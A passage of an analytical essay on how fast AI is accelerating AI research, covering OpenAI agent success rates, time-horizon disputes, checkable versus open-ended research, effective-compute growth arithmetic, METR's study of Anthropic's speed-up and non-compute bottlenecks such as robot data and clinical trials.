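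| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Ease of checking does not fully explain the order. Code that serves a model to users comes last, even though its output and speed are fairly easy to test. Agents did well at communication, which has no automatic test. This may be partly because serving code has less room for error, since one wrong line can break the system, while a slightly clumsy summary is still useful. The size and unfamiliarity of OpenAI's own code may also matter.

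The low rate for building training and testing environments fits METR's finding about evaluation design. In both jobs, the person has to decide what a good test would measure and come up with the standard that other work must meet.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. At the rates in the table, if researchers had delegated only serving code in March and monitoring had made up 39% of what they delegated by October, the overall rate would have risen from 25% to 46% without a better model. Nobody thinks the mix changed that much, and these rates cover tasks of every length, but a smaller shift could still account for several points of the increase.

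The mix of delegated work almost certainly changed. In May the agents did about half a working day's work per researcher each day, and by October they did 5.7 working days' worth. Researchers who delegate eleven times as much work are unlikely to delegate only the same kinds of job. The change could have pushed the success rate either way. Researchers may have added easy jobs that once seemed too small to delegate, or grown bolder and delegated jobs they would have kept for themselves in March. In the second case the models improved more than the figures suggest.

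The table has no row for choosing what to work on. In its September report, OpenAI sorted what agents did into six phases of research, from setting a direction to communicating the findings. Agent use grew in all six, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, but writing research and infrastructure code was by far the largest use, and Help Net Security reports that high-level planning remained rare. So the most detailed data on AI research inside a company provides very little evidence about the part of research that the verification argument concerns. People don't delegate decisions they think they make better themselves, and without delegation there is no success rate to publish.

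### Naam's shorter horizons

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses the same data for a broader attack on forecasts based on METR's chart. Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and Naam puts the 80% horizons at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. He compares these with the horizons that benchmark scores would have predicted. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model's score can be converted into a horizon. The conversion gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times the real figure.

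Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure upward to account for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. This is right for a comparison with METR, whose tasks are clear and solvable, but less suitable for judging whether AI can do research. A large part of a researcher's job is working out what a vague request means or noticing that it can't be done, so the unadjusted figure is more informative for that purpose.

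The comparison with benchmarks needs more correction than he gives it. The people METR times are new to the project, and Naam says an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's estimates are presumably for its own researchers, who know the code. A job that takes one of them 16 minutes could therefore count as up to 160 minutes on METR's scale, which would cut the gap from 33-fold to about threefold.

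Standards of success differ as well. METR's code study found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when a program graded its work and about eight minutes when maintainers did. If a similar sixfold difference separates METR's automatic scoring from the judgment of OpenAI's researchers, combining it with the tenfold difference in familiarity gives a factor of about 60, which is more than the whole gap. The two differences probably overlap, tenfold is the upper end of the estimate, and the sixfold difference comes from one model at a different success rate. But they are large enough to explain the gap without any further weakness in the models.

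The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain. Its predicted horizon is converted from an index score, and a score five points too high would double the prediction. And METR had only estimates of how long humans take on most of its longest tasks.

Naam is more convincing about what the numbers mean for users. Whatever explains the gap, a company that gives its own work to agents should expect them to be dependable for minutes, not for the "working week" that METR's chart might suggest.

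His other claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The published success rates give this some support. Drawing METR's curve through the middle of OpenAI's two length bands gives an 80% horizon that rose from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, while the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to more than two hours. Agents got much better at long tasks they had usually failed, but hardly more reliable on short ones.

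That calculation extrapolates a curve fitted to tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour, and it matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since his figure includes an upward adjustment. Success rates on short tasks, with the mix of tasks held fixed, would be a much better test. OpenAI also changed its method between its September and November reports, and Google has published data for only one period, so it has no trend. The 80% horizon could also rise slowly because researchers delegated more boldly. If they gave agents vaguer quarter-hour jobs in October than in June, the success rate on those jobs could stay flat while the agents improved.

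### Where the ideas came from

Data on tasks can't show who decided which tasks were worth doing, so OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited every central idea to a person and said models had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named, for both models.

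These are a few people's recollections about one company's models, and it is hard to divide credit for an idea that comes up in conversation. Researchers may also be inclined to credit themselves. Still, within about two months the models went from carrying out ideas to sometimes improving them, which is the direction the steady-gains view predicts. Something similar may be starting at Anthropic. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR found people still in control of research there, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

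OpenAI's staff believe they are still better than the models at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some said that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that people have to review closely before running it at scale. One pretraining researcher agreed that he was better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last long. Still, 27 of 28 researchers in another poll would rather work with the newest internal model than with both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

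In a METR experiment, AI agents worked alone on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. He praised one clever low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5. Competent but rarely original ideas are about what one would expect from a system that has read a great deal about how other people speed up training.

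On the human side of the same experiment, two of the contest's most active contributors told METR that most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work, which suggests how much they could gain from better judgment. If a person spends three-quarters of their time on failed ideas (an invented share), picking only the ideas that work would make them four times as fast, with no improvement in coding. An agent with poor judgment can make up for it by trying more ideas, but each try requires a training run. The contest's runs last under two minutes, while a run for a leading model can take months, so few developers could replace judgment with trial and error at that scale.

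The speedrun is also much more favourable to AI than most research. Its organisers chose the goal, and a clock measures the result.

### Does an open mathematical problem count?

Mathematics looks like the strongest counterexample to the verification argument. GPT-6 Astra has nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest tier, and AI has proved previously open results, which it couldn't have done by recalling the answers. A model that can settle questions that specialists could not answer seems able to do research.

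But a problem can be unsolved without being open-ended, if someone has already decided that the question is worth asking and stated it precisely enough for everyone to agree on what would answer it. In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean can also check a proof line by line once someone has written it in a formal language. An open problem with a formal statement is therefore a verifiable task, even though nobody knows the answer yet.

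| Task | Who chooses the question | Who or what checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath problem | The author of the problem | A program compares it with the known answer |
| Open problem, formal proof | Earlier mathematicians | A proof assistant |
| Open problem, proof in ordinary prose | Earlier mathematicians | Specialists, sometimes over years |
| NanoGPT speedrun | The contest's organisers | A clock |
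| Designing an evaluation for METR | METR sets the aim and the model decides what to test | METR's researchers |
| Starting a new line of research | The researcher | Later results and other people's opinions |

What extra compute can achieve depends on how answers are checked. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's attempts at a problem is a correct proof. With a proof assistant, a developer can run a thousand attempts and use the program to find the correct one. If the proofs are in ordinary prose and a specialist takes a day to read each, finding it could take about four years of work. The limit is then the number of readers, and ten times more compute would only add to the proofs waiting to be read.

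Prose proofs can be very slow to check. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales then led a project to write the whole proof in a form that computers could check, which finished in 2014. A proof assistant confirms that a formal proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but a person still has to make sure that the statement means what mathematicians meant by the problem.

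Even so, open problems test some judgment. A checker can confirm a finished proof, but it gives little help at the start, when there may be a dozen possible approaches and most lead nowhere. A model that finds a long proof has to decide which partial results are worth pursuing, and sometimes has to invent a new definition. This takes a kind of research taste, though somebody else chose the question. It is evidence that judgment can develop through practice on problems with checkable answers, and that evidence would be stronger if the proofs came from a few well-aimed attempts rather than thousands of attempts and a good checker. Developers could show which by publishing how many attempts each result took.

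Research requires choosing which questions to work on, and proving a given statement doesn't test that ability. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 problems that he thought should occupy the coming century, and mathematicians spent much of the century working on them. No program could have graded his list when he wrote it. A comparable test for AI would have models propose problems and mathematicians choose which ones they wanted to work on, without knowing which came from a model. The test would take almost no compute but a lot of mathematicians' time.

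## Would harder per unit of compute also mean slower?

A capability can take a thousand times more effective compute than anyone has today and still arrive within a few years, because effective compute multiplies every year. The wait depends on how many multiplications the gap contains:

years to close the gap = log(gap) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Suppose hardware and spending raise training compute fivefold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of it go three times as far. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year. The base-10 logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of 15 is about 1.18, so a thousandfold gap takes about 2.6 years to close. The table repeats the calculation with other assumed rates:

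| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | 1,000-fold gap | Million-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 6× | 30× | 2.0 years | 4.1 years |
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 2× | 3× | 6× | 3.9 years | 7.7 years |

At a constant growth rate, a millionfold gap in effective compute takes only twice as long to close as a thousandfold gap. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, underestimating a capability's threshold tenfold makes the predicted date about ten months too early. If it grows only sixfold a year when fifteenfold was expected, the predicted date for closing a thousandfold gap will be about 16 months too early. So even a good estimate of how much compute a capability needs gives only a rough date unless we also know how fast effective compute is growing.

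Faster growth in effective compute can also hide an increase in difficulty. If each tenfold increase in effective compute brought five tasks instead of ten, but the increases came twice as often, AI would solve as many new tasks a year as before. The low-hanging-fruit view could then be right about compute even though progress had not slowed.

### How long can training compute keep multiplying?

In 2025, Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030, when the largest models would use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. It thought the most credible reasons for the trend to break were a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or electricity. It also said that AI might automate much of AI research, which could push progress above the trend.

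Training compute probably can't grow at this rate much beyond 2030, based on two other numbers in the forecast. Epoch AI expected the total computing power of the world's leading AI chips to grow about 2.3-fold a year, and estimated that a leading training run used about 2.5% of it at a time. Over five years the total would grow about 64-fold and the largest run 1,000-fold, so the run's share would rise to about 39%. Longer runs would need a smaller share, but the largest run can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. Once it grew only as fast as the supply, and if algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow about sevenfold a year, close to the slowest row of the table.

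Even that may be optimistic, because the two factors aren't independent. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers need more compute to discover better algorithms, and some past innovations helped large training runs much more than small ones. If slower compute growth cut the algorithmic gain to twofold a year as well, effective compute would grow only fourfold, and closing a thousandfold gap would take five years.

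Ord's analysis of reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect progress to slow sooner, because another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would now make training much more expensive. Developers who use more inference compute instead need many of the same chips.

The main reply is that AI companies can now afford to spend much more. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. Epoch AI's forecast had extrapolated threefold growth.

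Much of the increase comes from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year and made up a growing share of the total, while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Todd didn't know whether Anthropic could keep up that pace once it could no longer take customers from OpenAI. Rising revenue is a good reason not to worry that developers will run out of money, but they could still run out of hardware, because they can't buy chips that haven't been made.

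### How much do better algorithms add?

The threefold and sixfold gains in the table are the two estimates by Ho and colleagues. They may differ because the first mostly reflects how well models predict text, while the second comes from newer models' benchmark scores, which reinforcement learning may improve much more than it improves text prediction.

The NanoGPT speedrun offers a more direct measurement because the hardware and the target never change. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements since May 2024 made training 33 times faster, which is nearly sixfold a year over about two years. But the volunteers worked on one small model, and they may have found speedups that a developer with a large budget had already found.

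Most such estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. Reaching a new result is harder because there is no earlier model whose methods developers can copy or whose output they can train on. Algorithmic gains are therefore probably smaller for capabilities that no model has yet than for the old results on which researchers measure them. An estimate of thirtyfold yearly growth in effective compute could be right for matching last year's best model but too high for reaching the missing capabilities.

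### The pace inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence that progress has recently sped up is METR's finding that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR's researchers also saw data on training methods, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. From all this, they judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

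We can turn that into a waiting time if we assume that the index rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute. If the pace doubles, effective compute must then grow 144-fold a year, instead of the twelvefold that Ord estimates. If training compute still supplies a factor of four, algorithms and everything else must supply a factor of 36, up from three. Closing a thousandfold gap would take about 1.4 years instead of 2.8. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, it would take between about 11 months and a little over two years.

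The 1.9-fold speed-up depends on the baseline, and METR acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, Infobae reports. If a normal pace were 25% faster than METR's baseline, the speed-up would shrink to about 1.5-fold.

Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because the speed-up is clearest in models they can't test. According to The Indian Express, the analysis included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it added newer, unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. He has always doubted that reading, but he considers it valid for someone without the internal data.

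METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public knows roughly how much Anthropic has sped up and very little about which inputs caused it.

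### Where the extra speed came from

METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

If METR is right, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) works this out in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the redacted evidence.

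First, effective compute depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, though Cotra allows for anything from two to three. Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If both matter equally, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much research labour. Third, each improvement is harder to find than the last. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, researchers may now need to work about ten times as fast.

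In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff similarly estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Cotra's figure depends on several assumptions, so its agreement with the polls adds little evidence.

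Her third step applies the low-hanging-fruit view to algorithms instead of tasks. The number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Progress could therefore slow down again even if none of the missing capabilities are especially hard. It could also keep accelerating, if better models speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. Cotra notes that naively extrapolating this acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year.

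Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit AI deserves. His argument concerns R&D compute, the calculation that runs experiments, which is separate from the compute that trains the final model. Researchers who produce more ideas need more experiments to test them, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand R&D compute in step with AI's help. He uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

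software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

When Tadepalli counts the likely growth in R&D compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half.

An invented example shows how that can happen. If labour and R&D compute both triple, software progress triples too. Tripling labour alone would have multiplied progress by about 1.8, so if we count labour first, it accounts for roughly 42% of the extra speed. If we count compute first, it multiplies progress by only about 1.6, which leaves about 68% for labour. The two inputs multiply each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. Either way, if Tadepalli is right, faster researchers alone would not have been enough, and Anthropic will need ever more chips for experiments to keep its pace. He concludes that this favours rules that restrict R&D compute.

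Imas and Garicano's broader objection is that much of the acceleration came from higher spending and other inputs. This can overlap with METR's account, since Anthropic may have spent more on experiments because AI had made them easier to write.

Alternatively, the acceleration may be temporary. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, suggests that developers have been scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point, a gain that can't last once the methods take up a large share of their budgets. He also points out that scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise faster at least 18 months before AI could have helped researchers much with their code. This is one commenter's argument about the wider acceleration since 2024, but it is consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, and with Ord's expectation that reinforcement learning would give a one-off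 boost.

### Gain per unit of which compute?

These disputes add another ambiguity to "harder per unit of compute". If training compute grew fourfold a year throughout, each fourfold increase used to come with one year's progress on Anthropic's index, but since October 2025 it has come with 1.9 years' worth. Measured against training compute, then, capabilities have recently become easier to gain.

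Capabilities may have become harder to gain per unit of all the compute Anthropic uses. That total includes experiments and the agents that help researchers, and both may have grown much faster than training compute. If growth in total compute had risen from fourfold a year to sixteenfold (an invented figure) while the pace of progress rose 1.9-fold, each tenfold increase in compute would have brought slightly less progress than before, because there would have been twice as many tenfold increases each year.

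Effective compute doesn't settle the question either, because analysts calculate it from results, crediting algorithms with any improvement that training compute doesn't explain. If they use the index both to estimate effective compute and to measure capability, the gain per tenfold increase will look constant whether or not it is. A fair test would estimate effective compute on one kind of task, such as predicting text, and measure capability on another, such as long projects with loose requirements.

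According to AP, METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, because Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check. If AI kept improving at messy tasks at the old pace, then in two years it would have made the progress that used to take nearly four years on checkable tasks, but only two years' worth on messy ones. The missing capabilities would seem to be getting harder per unit of compute, although only the pace on checkable tasks had changed.

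The index could also understate future progress. METR noted that progress may speed up further if AI automates more of the research, and better algorithms might lower the thresholds of messy tasks. Neither effect has shown up clearly in OpenAI's data on real research.

### Waiting for data, verdicts and trials

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously limit Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the study. The finding also covers only one language-model developer, and some of the missing capabilities depend on inputs that faster researchers and more chips don't directly supply.

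Robot data are one such input. By a crude estimate, a robot would need 11 million recorded hours to succeed at 90% of AgiBot's coarse tasks. If each operator recorded 2,000 hours a year, 5,000 operators would finish in about 13 months and 500 would need 11 years, regardless of how fast compute grew.

Developers of language models can get around a shortage of text partly by using compute to have models generate practice material. Epoch AI considered this one reason compute limits general-purpose language models more than data does. Robot developers can do the same only where their simulators are accurate enough.

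Training research judgment involves a different kind of wait. Suppose it takes two years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. A model that learns by choosing, waiting for the result and choosing again would get only two rounds of feedback in four years. With more compute, it could follow a hundred directions at once and learn far more per round, but each round would still take two years. Compute could shorten the wait only if judgment learned on quick experiments carried over to slow ones, and there is still little evidence that it does.

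Such waits can be long in medicine. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that, under current regulations, AI was unlikely to increase the number of drugs approved by 2030, because the drugs that would pass clinical trials by then were already in development. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, an AI that designed it in a month would shorten the process from ten years to about eight, even if the design were a great scientific achievement. Epoch AI expected mathematics and software to benefit sooner because they depend less on physical experiments.

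These waits can be shortened. A company can hire more operators, a regulator can change how trials work, and Epoch AI expected that abundant digital research would create strong incentives to speed up the physical part. But such changes depend on money, institutions and the time bodies take to respond to drugs, none of which is tied to the growth of compute.

When a capability needs several inputs, it arrives only when the slowest one is ready. For example, open-ended research in some field might require 1,000 times today's effective compute and two rounds of feedback that take two years each. If effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, there would be enough of it in 2.6 years, but the feedback would take four. If algorithms improved twice as fast, there would be enough compute in about 1.8 years, but the capability would still take four.
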